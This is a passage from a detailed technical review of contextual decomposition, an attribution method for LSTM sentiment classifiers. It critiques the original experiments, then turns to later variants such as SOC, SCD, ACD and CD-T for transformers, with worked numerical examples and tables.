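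The paper doesn't explain why CD's correlation is so much lower on Yelp. One possible reason is that the linear model for Yelp also has coefficients for short word sequences. If "great food" has its own coefficient, the coefficient for "great" captures only part of the word's usual effect.

### Short phrases that contradict their surroundings

"Used to be my favorite" could be an isolated case, so Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp reviews for more examples. They looked for strongly positive or negative phrases of at most five words that contain a shorter phrase with strong sentiment of the opposite kind. They scored the phrases with the linear model that uses word sequences, and counted scores above 1.5 as strongly positive and scores below −1.5 as strongly negative. In a two-class logistic regression, a score of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the positive class by about 4.5.

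If a method can tell the shorter phrase from its surroundings, it should give mostly positive scores to the positive phrases and mostly negative scores to the negative ones. The two groups of scores had nearly the same distribution under all four older methods but were clearly separated under CD. The paper shows this only in plots, and it calls the separation significant without reporting a statistical test, the size of the gap or the number of phrases.

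The way the search chose its cases also widens the contrast between the methods. Every subphrase in the sample is part of a phrase with the opposite sentiment. A score that mixes a word's own sentiment with that of its neighbours will therefore be too low for positive subphrases and too high for negative ones, which pushes the two distributions together. In ordinary text, where a positive word usually has positive neighbours, the same mixing would push them apart. The experiment detects mixing well, but it can't show how often the older scores would mislead a reader of a typical review.

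The experiments also treat the linear model's coefficients as the correct scores. If a phrase was rare in training and its coefficient is therefore poor, a method that describes the LSTM accurately will look wrong. This risk is greater for phrases than for single words, since a sequence of words occurs less often than the words in it.

### Long phrases that contradict the whole review

The third experiment used human judgement in place of the linear model. Murdoch and colleagues searched SST for reviews in which a phrase covering between one third and two thirds of the text had the opposite label to the whole review. Their example, a negative review, begins "It's easy to love Robin Tunney", praises the actress's looks and acting, and then complains that "it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". Of the five methods, only CD gave the opening a positive score.

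To compare the methods across all such phrases, the researchers used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Let $F_-(x)$ be the share of negative phrases with a score of at most $x$, and $F_+(x)$ the same share for positive phrases. The one-sided version of the statistic is the largest difference between the two at any cut-off:

$$D = \max_x \left[ F_-(x) - F_+(x) \right]$$

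It is 1 if every negative phrase scores lower than every positive phrase. It would be 0.74 if, for example, 87% of the negative phrases but only 13% of the positive ones scored below some cut-off.

The statistic can also be read as an accuracy. If one labels every phrase above the best cut-off positive and every other phrase negative, the success rates for the two groups average $(1 + D)/2$.

| Method | $D$ | Average success rate at the best cut-off |
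|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.74 | 87% |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Occlusion | 0.58 | 79% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 66.5% |
| Cell decomposition | 0 | 50% |

Cell decomposition got a zero because its distributions were reversed, with negative phrases scoring higher than positive ones, and the one-sided statistic can't go below zero. The negative phrases in this sample all come from positive reviews, so the scores may still contain information, but they seem to reflect the sentiment of the whole review rather than that of the phrase.

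$D$ also doesn't measure whether scores have the right sign, because the best cut-off need not be zero. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases, so at a cut-off of zero its $D$ could be at most 0.13, even if every negative phrase had a negative score. The reported 0.33 must come from a cut-off below zero, which means integrated gradients ordered the phrases partly correctly despite the wrong signs. For CD, the paper describes a very clear difference between the groups but doesn't report how many phrases had the right sign.

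Murdoch and colleagues support their case by saying that gradient times input and occlusion, the closest competitors to CD in this test, were the weakest methods on word scores. That is true for Yelp, but this test used SST, where cell decomposition (0.490) was weaker than occlusion (0.510). Their broader point still holds, because CD came first in both tests on SST and no other method was in the top two in both.

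Part of CD's lead could come from how the baselines scored phrases. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and cell decomposition could only add up word scores, which seems like a disadvantage for phrases that cover half a review. This can't explain the whole ranking, though, because gradient times input did slightly better than occlusion, which can remove the whole phrase at once.

A more serious gap is that the paper lacks the simple baseline of feeding the LSTM each phrase alone and reading off the logits. This is the closest equivalent to what SST's raters did, since they judged each phrase without seeing the sentence around it. It needs no decomposition and might separate the two groups as well as CD does. Without that comparison, the 0.74 shows that CD is better than four other attribution methods at this task, but not that the task requires anything as elaborate as CD.

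The search also differs slightly from its stated purpose, which was to find phrases that go against the LSTM's prediction. It compares each phrase with the review's human label instead. The LSTM gets about one review in eight wrong, and probably more among reviews that mix praise and complaint. When it is wrong, a phrase that goes against the label agrees with the prediction, so a method whose scores are biased towards the overall prediction would get the right answer by accident.

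### Negation

The other experiment using human labels concerns interaction scores, which only CD and occlusion can produce. Murdoch and colleagues used SST's parse trees to find phrases of fewer than ten words that split into a negation and a part with its own sentiment. The first half had to contain one of eleven words, such as "not", "n't", "never" or "lacks", among its first two words. Because the labels are noisy, they also accepted some phrases whose second half was neutral as a whole but contained a non-neutral phrase. They called each full phrase a positive or negative negation according to its human label, so "isn't a bad film" is a positive negation and "isn't very interesting" is a negative one.

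The researchers computed the interaction score of each negation and, for comparison, of every phrase of fewer than five words. With CD, the positive and negative negations formed two clearly distinct groups near the outer edges of the distribution for all short phrases. With occlusion, the two groups overlapped noticeably around zero, so occlusion missed many of the negations. Again, the paper shows this only as a plot, without counting the phrases or measuring the overlap.

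An interaction score can be correct even when the phrase score is wrong. Suppose CD gave "bad" a score of −2, "not" −1 and "not bad" −0.5. The interaction score would be strongly positive, at 2.5, but the phrase would still count as negative. The experiment shows that combining the words shifts the score in the right direction, but it doesn't show that the shift is large enough to give the phrase the right sign.

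Positive negations could also get a positive interaction score without any mechanism for negation. If "not" and "bad" both have negative scores, their joint effect may be smaller than the sum of their separate effects because the network's response flattens out. For example, tanh(−1) is −0.76, so two such terms add up to −1.52, but tanh(−2) is only −0.96. The difference of +0.56 looks like a positive interaction. This can't explain the negative negations, because "not" and "good" have scores of opposite sign. The flattening should also affect any pair of negative words, yet the negations had interactions that stood out from those of ordinary phrases. That comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the negations could have up to nine words and the ordinary phrases at most four, and longer phrases may have larger interactions.

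Together, the two groups are fairly good evidence that the LSTM handles these negations differently from other combinations of words. The list of negation words doesn't include "no", "without" or "hardly", so the result doesn't cover every form of English negation.

### Phrases with similar vectors

CD computes a phrase's score from a vector, the phrase's part of the final hidden state. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors over all occurrences of a word in the training and validation sets, and did the same for interactions between two parts. They then found the nearest neighbours of five examples by cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length.

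| Example | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| not entertaining | not funny, not engaging, never satisfactory |
| not bad | never dull, n't drag, never fails |
| very funny | entertaining romp, very good, surprisingly sweet |
| entertaining | intelligent, engaging, satisfying |
| bad | dull, drag, awful |

The neighbours share the example's sentiment, as expected from a network trained only to separate positive from negative. "Not bad" and "very funny" are both favourable, but all five neighbours that the paper lists for "not bad" negate something undesirable, while those of "very funny" are plain praise. The vectors therefore seem to retain something about how a phrase gets its sentiment.

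The paper calls this evidence anecdotal. The researchers chose the five examples, and the table has no comparison with another method. GloVe already places words such as "dull" and "dreary" near each other, so simply averaging the original word vectors might produce a similar list. The table is not enough to support a general claim about phrase meanings.

### Did the network learn from phrase labels?

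SST's phrase labels can serve for training as well as evaluation. A training program can treat each labelled phrase as an extra short review. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.sst*, a standard loader for the dataset, has a setting for this that is off by default. The 2018 paper says that the LSTM was trained on the two-class version of SST but does not say whether the training data included the phrases.

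The published code doesn't settle the matter. In his dissertation, *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, Murdoch (2019) describes the training in the same words as the paper. He adds that the experiments ran in Torch, an older framework, and that the public PyTorch release contains a translation of the code for computing CD scores. He doesn't mention the program that trained the original network in his description of the release.

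The LSTM behind the 2018 results probably learned from phrase labels, though this is not certain. The evidence is in the CD program in INK Lab's repository, the file with Murdoch's 2018 copyright notice. The program first loads SST with the phrases included and uses them to build the vocabulary, the numbered list through which a network looks up its word vectors. According to a comment, this is done "so inputs are right". The program then loads the data again without the phrases, to get full sentences to explain. The numbering has to match the one from training, and adding the phrases can change it by changing how often each word occurs. The network that this code was written for had therefore probably learned from the phrases too. But it was a PyTorch network and may not have been a copy of the one in the paper, and INK Lab may have edited the function.

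If the LSTM was trained on the labelled phrases, the experiments with human labels are less impressive. Training would have pushed the LSTM to give each phrase, on its own, the label that the raters gave it. CD is meant to recover what a phrase contributes by itself, so a match between its scores and the labels would partly reflect that training. The problem is worst for negation, because the search for negated phrases ran over the training set. Potts, one of SST's creators, describes a version of the dataset in which only the training file contains separate phrases. The LSTM would then have seen "isn't a bad film" as a separate training example, with the same label that was later used to sort it in the experiment.

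The comparison between methods would still be fair in one respect, because all five explained the same network. But CD might have a smaller lead, or none, on an LSTM trained only on whole reviews, since that training does less to make the network evaluate each phrase separately. The claim that the LSTM learned to handle negation would also need qualifying, because the training data would have included thousands of labelled short phrases as well as labelled whole reviews.

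Phrase labels may also help explain the gap between the two datasets in the first experiment. SST labels single words as well as longer phrases, so the LSTM could have learned the sentiment of many words directly, and a linear model trained on the same data would have learned it too. That would raise the correlation on SST for reasons that have little to do with CD. Yelp has no phrase labels, so its word scores and the search for cases like "favorite" avoid this problem, but both are judged against a linear model.

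To account for this issue in its own experiments, INK Lab instructs users to remove the phrases from BERT's training data before evaluating explanations, and its example command for the LSTM also leaves them out. The lab's later correlation tests on both kinds of network are therefore a better guide to whether phrase scores match human labels when the network hasn't learned from those labels.

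## Does a phrase's score depend on the phrase alone?

Murdoch and colleagues describe the phrase part as the contribution that results "solely" from the chosen phrase. A good match with linear coefficients or human labels can't establish this, because scores could match both fairly well and still shift with the surrounding words. Two objections to the claim follow from the algorithm itself. CD's split is only one of many that add up to the same logit, so what counts as the phrase's own contribution depends on convention. Even under CD's conventions, the surrounding words influence the phrase part.

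### Many splits add up

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, generalised CD so that the analyst chooses which products count towards the phrase. Like INK Lab's program, their version merges the current word with the phrase part or the rest before it splits a gate. This reduces each cell update from 24 products to 15, of which the 2018 rule gives five to the phrase. Each product could go to either part, so there are $2^{15}$, or 32,768, ways to sort them, and in every case the parts add up to the LSTM's cell state.

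Jumelet and his co-authors mainly changed how the method treats products of a phrase share and a context share, which the 2018 rule always assigns to the rest. They count such a product towards the phrase if the phrase supplies the content and the context controls the gate, and assign it to the rest if the roles are reversed. They argue that in "The boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends only on "boys", but the words in between determine when the network should use that information. The 2018 rule would discard this information as an interaction. They also split the output gate, and they credit the phrase with the product of two biases while the network processes the phrase.

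The choice of rule can change a phrase's score a great deal. In the earlier forget-gate example, the LSTM reduces a cell entry to 0.05. The 2018 rule gives the phrase a contribution of 0.80 to that entry, while the generalised rule gives it 0.05 because it also assigns the phrase the −0.75 that comes from other words.

The earlier example of an input gate of 0.8 and a candidate update of 0.2 shows the same freedom. With the shares held fixed, four ways of sorting their product of 0.16 give:

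| Products that count towards the phrase | Phrase part | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase × phrase, phrase × bias (the 2018 rule) | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| The same, plus context gate × phrase content and bias × bias | 0.57 | −0.41 |
| Every product with a phrase share in it | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| Phrase × phrase and context gate × phrase content only | 0.18 | −0.02 |

Jumelet and colleagues used the second and fourth rules in their experiments. The fourth leaves out the biases to test how much a prediction depends on them.

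Jumelet and his co-authors also object to putting the bias first when dividing up a gate, because they think this gives the bias too large a share. Suppose a tanh receives 1 from the bias and 2 from the phrase, so its output is tanh(3), or 0.995. With the bias first, the bias gets 0.762 and the phrase 0.233. Averaging over both orderings gives the bias 0.396 and the phrase 0.599. They prefer averaging because it treats all terms alike.

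### What the choice changes in practice

Jumelet and his co-authors tested their version on a language model, a network that predicts the next word. The model was a two-layer LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. The first task was number agreement, which tests, for example, whether the model scores "greet" higher than "greets" after "The boys near the car". The researchers compared the two verb forms' scores from the whole model, from the biases alone, and from the subject with all bias products left out. They repeated the decompositions with the bias fixed in first position. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct verb form scored higher.

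| Sentences | Whole model | Biases alone | Subject without biases | Subject without biases, bias first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular subject | 100 | 97.3 | 69.7 | 7.7 |
| Simple, plural subject | 100 | 32.7 | 100 | 65.7 |
| Singular subject, plural noun in between | 87.2 | 98.8 | 60.5 | 14.3 |
| Plural subject, singular noun in between | 92.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 82.7 |

The researchers conclude that the model treats the singular as a default. The biases alone favour a singular verb nearly every time, and the model needs evidence from the subject to choose a plural one. In the training text, the plural forms of the tested verbs were more than five times as frequent as the singular, so the default doesn't simply reflect how often each form appeared.

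The paper notes that this conclusion holds under both orderings, but the two right-hand columns differ on the singular noun itself. Without the biases, a singular subject usually favors the correct verb when the analyst averages over all orderings, and almost always favors the wrong one when the bias comes first. Both columns use the same network and sentences, and both decompositions sum to the network's output. An analyst who saw only the last column might conclude that singular nouns carry no usable number information in this model, which is inconsistent with the other column.

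The second task tested the choice between "he" and "she" in sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she". With one male and one female noun, the model ranked "he" above "she" in 58.6% of sentences when the subject was male and in 37.0% when it was female. With two female nouns, it did so in 1.2%. When the researchers replaced the nouns with stereotypically female job titles, such as "nurse", the figure rose to 84.6%. They see a male default here too, and the biases alone favoured "he" in every sentence with unambiguous nouns.

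The pronoun scores also depend heavily on the output layer's bias, which is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". In sentences with two female nouns, the subject's score favoured "he" 77.2% of the time when the researchers added this bias and 0.8% when they left it out. The first figure reflects the subject's contribution combined with the model's default preference for "he", while the second reflects the subject's contribution alone.

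These experiments show that a phrase's score has a definite meaning only together with the rules that produced it. An analyst has to choose among the rules based on the question they want to answer or on some outside test. The experiments did not involve sentiment, and biases may matter less in a sentiment classifier.

### Words that don't separate

Some of this freedom would hardly matter if words contributed almost independently, since there would be few interactions to assign. Saphra and Lopez tested this with the interdependence measure described earlier and found that it was generally lower for words further apart in the grammar. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), an earlier version of the work, applied the measure to logits instead of hidden states. Saphra and Lopez expect the measure to be higher for an idiom such as "piece of cake" than for "slice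 of cake", whose meaning follows from its words.

They also created artificial data to see when interactions arise. The training text was a million random symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000. In 1,000 places they inserted an opening symbol and, a fixed number of positions later, a closing symbol, much as "or" follows "either". In one version, the sequences between the two symbols appeared only there. In the other, each sequence also appeared 1,000 times elsewhere, so the network could memorise it.

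The networks that had memorised the sequences failed to predict the closing symbol when unfamiliar symbols came between it and the opening symbol in test texts. They still appear to have learned the rule, because when Saphra and Lopez used CD to isolate the opening symbol, its phrase part predicted the closing symbol in the right place. Saphra and Lopez attribute the failure to interactions between the opening symbol and the sequence after it. Consistent with this, interdependence between the two was substantially higher in these networks and increased during training.

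Saphra and Lopez's explanation relies on CD having separated the opening symbol from what followed. They acknowledge that changing the other words might alter the part of the output that CD assigns to the phrase. They call this problem crucial because their measure is built from the interactions that CD assigns to the rest of the output.

### How the context gets into the phrase part

Jin, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, show that the phrase part does depend on the other words. The cause is the averaging rule. When a tanh receives a phrase term $\beta$ and a context term $\gamma$, half of the phrase's share comes from the ordering in which the phrase is added last. That half is $\tanh(\beta + \gamma) - \tanh(\gamma)$, divided by two, and it changes with the context. For a phrase term of 1 the shares are:

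| Context term | Share of the phrase |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.48 |
| −0.5 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.40 |

Words that are supposed to be excluded can therefore reduce the same phrase term's share by nearly half. CD's sorting rule doesn't prevent this, because the context has already affected the size of the phrase's own shares. Splitting the output gate doesn't prevent it either, though it does remove another way the context affects the score.

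In a single tanh with a phrase term of 1, the other half of the share is fixed at 0.38, so the share always lies between 0.38 and about 0.84, and the context can't reverse its sign. The final score isn't guaranteed to stay within such limits or keep its sign, because CD multiplies the shares and feeds the results into the gates at the next word. Jin and his co-authors prove that a phrase's score depends on its context but do not report how far a typical score moves when the context changes.

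They raise the same objection to agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), an extension of CD to further kinds of network layer. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$, ACD gives the phrase a portion of the bias:

$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b$$

If $W\beta$ and $b$ are both 1, the phrase part is 1.5 when $W\gamma$ is 1 and 1.25 when $W\gamma$ is 3. So the context affects the phrase part even before the network applies a nonlinear function.

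A different ordering would remove the dependence on context. If the phrase's term $p$ always came directly after the bias, its share of a gate would be $\sigma(b + p) - \sigma(b)$, which has no context term. The bias and the phrase would together get $\sigma(b + p)$, the gate's value when everything else is zero. If the same ordering also applied to the output gate and the final tanh, the calculation would match running the LSTM with every other word blanked out, apart from the product of two biases. A context-free split whose parts sum to the total is therefore possible, but it describes how the network responds to mostly blank text, which is very different from a review.

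### Why interaction scores need context independence

Jin and colleagues want phrase scores to have two properties. The first is non-additivity, meaning a phrase's score may differ from the sum of its words' scores. CD has this property. The second is context independence, meaning a phrase gets the same score whatever words surround it.

They derive the second requirement from the way game theory defines an interaction. Let $v$ be the value of a group of players, here the network's output for a group of words, and let $S$ be a set of words already present. The interaction between phrases $p_1$ and $p_2$ is then

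$$I_S(p_1, p_2) = v(S \cup p_1 \cup p_2) - v(S \cup p_1) - v(S \cup p_2) + v(S)$$

The term $v(S \cup p_1)$ doesn't involve $p_2$, so to find the interaction between "not" and "good", we need to know what "good" does when "not" is absent. CD scores "good" with "not" in the context, and the context affects the score. Its interaction score therefore subtracts the wrong quantity, at least by this definition.

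For example, suppose the whole input to a single tanh consists of two phrases that contribute 1 and −2. CD gives them 0.48 and −1.24, and it gives the combined phrase −0.76. The separate scores add up to the combined one, so CD's interaction score is zero. CD thus misses the game-theoretic interaction, which with $S$ empty is $\tanh(-1) - \tanh(1) - \tanh(-2)$, or −0.56. CD also finds no interaction between the two equal negative terms discussed earlier in connection with "not bad" when they are the whole input. Its interaction score reflects the flattening of tanh only when other words contribute too: with two terms of −1 and a context term of 1, the score is +0.28.

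CD still detects interactions that come from the products in the cell update, so this doesn't invalidate the negation experiment. But it means the size of an interaction score has no simple interpretation.

If $S$ is empty, the scores also suit a tree of phrases, with single words at the bottom and the full sentence at the top. A word's score does not depend on its neighbours, and a larger phrase's score adds the interactions among its own words.

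### Averaging over other contexts

Instead of blanking out the context, Jin and his co-authors average over many contexts. They first define a version that varies only the words near the phrase. Let $x$ be the text, $p$ the phrase and $s$ the network's logits. Take out the words within $N$ positions of the phrase and call the remaining text, which still contains the phrase, $x_{-\delta}$. Let $\hat{x}_\delta$ be a set of replacement words. The N-context independent importance of the phrase is

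$$\phi(p, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\left[\, s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta) \,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over possible replacements, and $\setminus p$ means that the phrase is masked. In "The film is very interesting", with "very" as the phrase and $N = 1$, the words "is" and "interesting" vary. For each replacement one computes the logits with and without "very", and the score is the average difference. If $N$ grows to the length of the sentence, the score no longer depends on the original context:

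$$\phi^g(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, s(x) - s(x \setminus p) \mid p \subseteq x \,\right]$$

This is the phrase's average effect over all texts that contain it.

Most longer phrases occur rarely or only once in the training reviews, which is too few to estimate the average directly. The researchers therefore trained a language model on those reviews to propose replacements. The model, a bidirectional LSTM, can use words on either side of the gap and has the same size settings as the LSTM classifier. They mention that drawing the words from a masked language model, a network trained to fill gaps, is more accurate but takes more computation.

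Sampling and occlusion (SOC) is the simpler of their two algorithms. It has three steps:

1. The language model draws $K$ sets of replacements for the words within $N$ positions of the phrase.
2. For each set, the classifier processes the altered text twice, once with the phrase in place and once with padding, a filler input, where the phrase was.
3. The phrase score is the average of the $K$ differences between the two logits.

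In an invented example, SOC scores "good" in a review that contains "not good" by sampling three contexts. Removing "good" lowers the positive logit by 2.1 in a favourable context and by 1.1 in a neutral one, but raises it by 0.4 in a context with "never". The score is the average drop, about 0.93. Ordinary occlusion would use only the original sentence and might well give "good" a negative score. SOC needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works with any classifier.

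Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) keeps CD's layer-by-layer calculation and replaces the rule for activation functions:

1. The language model draws $K$ sets of replacements, as in SOC.
2. The classifier processes each altered text, and the program records the input $h$ that reaches each activation function.
3. The program then carries the phrase part through the network. At each activation function it computes the new phrase part from the recorded inputs, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of recorded values:

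$$\beta' = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{h \in \mathcal{S}} \left[\, \sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta) \,\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ stands for any activation function. Each term is the change that the phrase causes in one sampled context. If $\sigma$ is tanh, the phrase term is 1, and the sampled context terms are 0, −2 and 2, then the recorded inputs are 1, −1 and 3. The three changes are 0.76, 0.20 and 0.03, and their average is 0.33. The phrase gets this share regardless of the context term in the original sentence.

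The experiments used $K = 20$ samples and $N = 10$ words to balance speed and quality. More samples generally brought the scores closer to human labels and linear coefficients. A wider region helped at first and then made little difference. Jin and his co-authors take this as a sign that distant words rarely interact, but they also suspect that the language model limits the results. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Sampling the context also worked better than padding it.

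With $N = 10$, the scores depend partly on the context. Words further from the phrase remain in place, and SST reviews can have up to 52 words. The language model also conditions on the phrase and these distant words when generating replacements, so a different review can lead to different samples. The scores depend on the language model as well as the classifier, so training a different language model may change them.

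The averaging also takes a lot of computation. With 20 samples, SOC runs the classifier 40 times for each phrase, or 3,160 times for the 79 phrases in the parse tree of a 40-word review. CD needs 79 runs for the same review, each taking somewhat more computation than a run of the classifier.

The logit for a phrase fed in alone is also independent of the context, and it takes much less computation. Jin and his co-authors object that a classifier trained on whole sentences may respond oddly to fragments. They trained an LSTM on the usual sentences plus single words with reversed labels. It classified sentences as well as before, but the correlation between its responses to single words and the linear coefficients fell to −0.38, while the correlations for SCD and SOC stayed above 0.60. Feeding a word alone into that network accurately shows how the network treats the word in isolation, but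 not what the word does in a sentence.

Masking has a similar weakness, since a review with half its words replaced by padding is also unusual. The researchers tried filling the gaps with sampled words instead and found no improvement.

### In this sentence or on average?

Someone who wants to know why a network labelled a particular review negative may not care how a phrase behaves in other contexts. In "used to be my favorite", it may be useful to know that "favorite" strengthens the complaint, which a context-independent score would hide. For that reader, the context dependence that Jin et al. criticise provides part of the explanation.

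Their formula allows for this by letting the analyst keep some context words fixed and average over the rest. In "not very interesting", with "not" fixed, both "interesting" and "very interesting" get negative scores, because removing either makes the sentence less negative. The interaction between "very" and "interesting" is positive, since "very" softens the negative effect. Without "not", "interesting" and "very interesting" would both get positive scores. Both sets of scores can be right, provided the reader knows which context words the analyst kept.

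The methods therefore answer different questions:

| Method | Question that its score answers |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | How would the logit of this text change without the phrase? |
| Generalised CD, with context gates counted for the phrase | How much of the phrase's content reaches the output after the other words have acted on it? |
| SCD and SOC | What does the phrase usually do to the logit when its neighbours vary? |
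| Phrase fed in alone | What does the network predict from the phrase without a sentence? |

CD is harder to classify. At each activation, the averaging rule gives half weight to the phrase's effect in its actual context and half to its effect without that context. The sorting rule then removes the products involving context words. The score therefore mixes the phrase's effect in this sentence with its effect in isolation, and the user can't tell how much each contributed. SCD or SOC is better suited to checking whether a network has learned that "favorite" is favourable. Occlusion more directly measures what the word did in one misclassified review, although it doesn't show which other words were responsible.

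## How is the decomposition carried over to transformers?

The 2018 rules cover the operations in an LSTM. A transformer such as BERT also contains attention, layer normalisation and an activation function called GELU, and CD needs a rule for each. Adaptations of CD to transformers differ mainly in their rule for attention, and the choice of rule can change a phrase's share of a single attention step by almost half.

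Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) first extended CD to image networks in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, where they rewrote it as rules for single layers. Each rule takes the two parts from the layer below and returns two parts that add up to the layer's output, so a new kind of network only needs rules for its layer types. These rules are part of ACD, which also builds a tree of phrases from the scores, but they work without the tree.

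### Rules for linear layers and ReLU

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. The product splits exactly into $W\beta$ for the phrase and $W\gamma$ for the rest, and Singh and colleagues divide the bias in proportion to the absolute sizes of these two terms. Jin and colleagues criticised this rule for letting the context affect the phrase part. If $W\beta$ is 1, $W\gamma$ is 3 and the bias is 2, the phrase takes a quarter of the bias, so the phrase part becomes 1.5 and the rest 4.5. The LSTM rules instead kept the bias as a separate term inside each gate and assigned its products afterwards.

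Image networks mostly use the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The new rule applies ReLU to the phrase part alone and gives the remainder to the rest:

$$\beta_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$
$$\gamma_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$

The results can differ a good deal from those of the 2018 averaging rule:

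| Phrase term | Rest term | Output of ReLU | Phrase part, averaging | Phrase part, phrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the second row, the context switches the unit off, but the new rule still assigns the phrase the full 1. In the third row, the phrase lowers the output from 3 to 2, but the new rule assigns none of that decrease to the phrase.

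The last two rules cover max pooling and dropout. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest number in each group, so its rule keeps both parts of that number. Dropout multiplies activations by fixed factors, and its rule multiplies both parts by the same factors. Scoring one group of pixels or words takes about as much computation as one ordinary run of the network.

Singh and colleagues first extended the LSTM rules directly, but this did not perform well on deep image classifiers. They illustrate the problem with VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, using maps that colour each region of a picture by its score. Under the old rules, scores became unrealistically large in regions that should have had no influence on the decision. Dividing the bias made the maps less noisy, and the new ReLU rule removed the extreme values. Neither change had a large effect on the smaller networks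 for film reviews and handwritten digits.

The extreme values probably come from the phrase part and the remainder cancelling each other. An ordinary ReLU network sets negative values to zero at every layer, which helps keep its numbers moderate. The averaging rule lets a negative phrase part through and balances it with a larger positive remainder. Both can then grow from layer to layer while their sum stays small. Under the new rule, the phrase part passes through the layers much as an ordinary input would.

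In a network with only linear and ReLU layers and no biases, the phrase part is exactly what the network would compute if everything outside the phrase were blank. The context can affect the phrase part only through how the biases are shared and which values max-pooling selects. Singh and colleagues compared CD with this blanking on VGG-16 and found the two similar in early layers but visibly different in later ones.

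They justify the new rules by how the maps look. This is a reasonable way to catch an absurd result, but a map can look sensible and still misrepresent the network.

The phrase-alone rule also causes problems for functions that aren't zero at zero. Since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the rule would credit a phrase with 0.5 of an LSTM gate's value even if the phrase contributed nothing to the gate's input. Singh and colleagues state the rule only for ReLU, but Jin and colleagues describe it as ACD's rule for activation functions in general. In their tests, ACD did much worse than CD on an LSTM trained on film reviews, which doesn't fit well with the small effect Singh and colleagues reported. If Jin and colleagues applied the rule to the LSTM's gates, this may be part of the reason.

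### What an attention head computes

Attention updates the vector $x$ at one position using the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_l$ at all the positions it can see. Learned linear maps turn $x$ into a query $q$, and each $x_i$ into a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The head compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

$$a_i = \frac{q^\top k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$
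$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{a_j}}$$
$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The second equation is the softmax function, which a classifier also uses to turn logits into probabilities. A layer runs several heads in parallel and joins their outputs. In BERT each position can attend to the whole text, while in a generative model such as GPT each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

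A phrase can affect $y$ through its values, which supply content, or through the query and keys, which determine the weights. The second route always involves other words because the weights have a fixed total, so if the key of "good" attracts more weight, every other position gets less. Attention poses the same problem as an LSTM gate, because one vector controls how much of another passes through, and CD needs a rule for whether to attribute that amount to the word that supplied the content.

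### Three treatments of the weights

Jin and colleagues applied SCD, their version of CD that averages over sampled contexts, to a 12-layer BERT model. They did not decompose the attention softmax, so the attention weights act as fixed multipliers, and a phrase gets credit for the content it supplies but not for its effect on the weights. They also scored BERT with CD and ACD for comparison, but did not report how either handled the softmax. That choice may partly explain the weak results of CD and ACD on BERT.

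Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) comes from Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*. The first version of the paper appeared in July 2024 under another title, *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*. It splits only the value vectors, so the phrase part of a head's output is

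$$\beta_y = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \beta_{v,i}$$

where $\beta_{v,i}$ is the phrase part of the value at position $i$. As in SCD, the weights stay whole.

The revision that Hsu and colleagues posted in March 2025 splits the queries, keys and softmax too. All three linear maps follow the bias rule of Singh and colleagues. The phrase part of the query then meets the phrase part of each key, and a softmax turns the results into a separate set of weights for the phrase:

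$$a^\beta_i = \frac{\beta_{k,i}^\top\, \beta_q}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$
$$\alpha^\beta = \text{softmax}(a^\beta)$$
$$\beta_y = \sum_i \alpha^\beta_i\, \beta_{v,i}$$

The rest is whatever remains of each quantity, so the parts add up at every step.

The older version includes experiments on film reviews, with phrases that CD-T rated highest in a BERT sentiment classifier. Those phrases are evidence about the value-only rule but not about the full rule, which may rank them differently.

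### One attention step under both rules

Suppose a head can see two words. One is the phrase, with a value of 2, and the other lies outside it, with a value of 1. The query comes from the word outside. The weights are 0.9 for the phrase and 0.1 for the other word, and there are no biases. The output is

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.9$$

The value-only rule gives the phrase $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ and leaves 0.1 for the rest. Under the full rule, the phrase part of the query is zero because the query comes from another word. Both entries of $a^\beta$ are then zero, so their softmax is 0.5 and 0.5. The phrase gets $0.5 \times 2 = 1.0$, and the rest gets 0.9.

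The full rule gives the phrase 1.0 whatever the real weights are. If the head had given the phrase a weight of 0.01, the output would be only 1.01, and the full rule would still attribute 1.0 of it to the phrase. The value-only rule would attribute 0.02.

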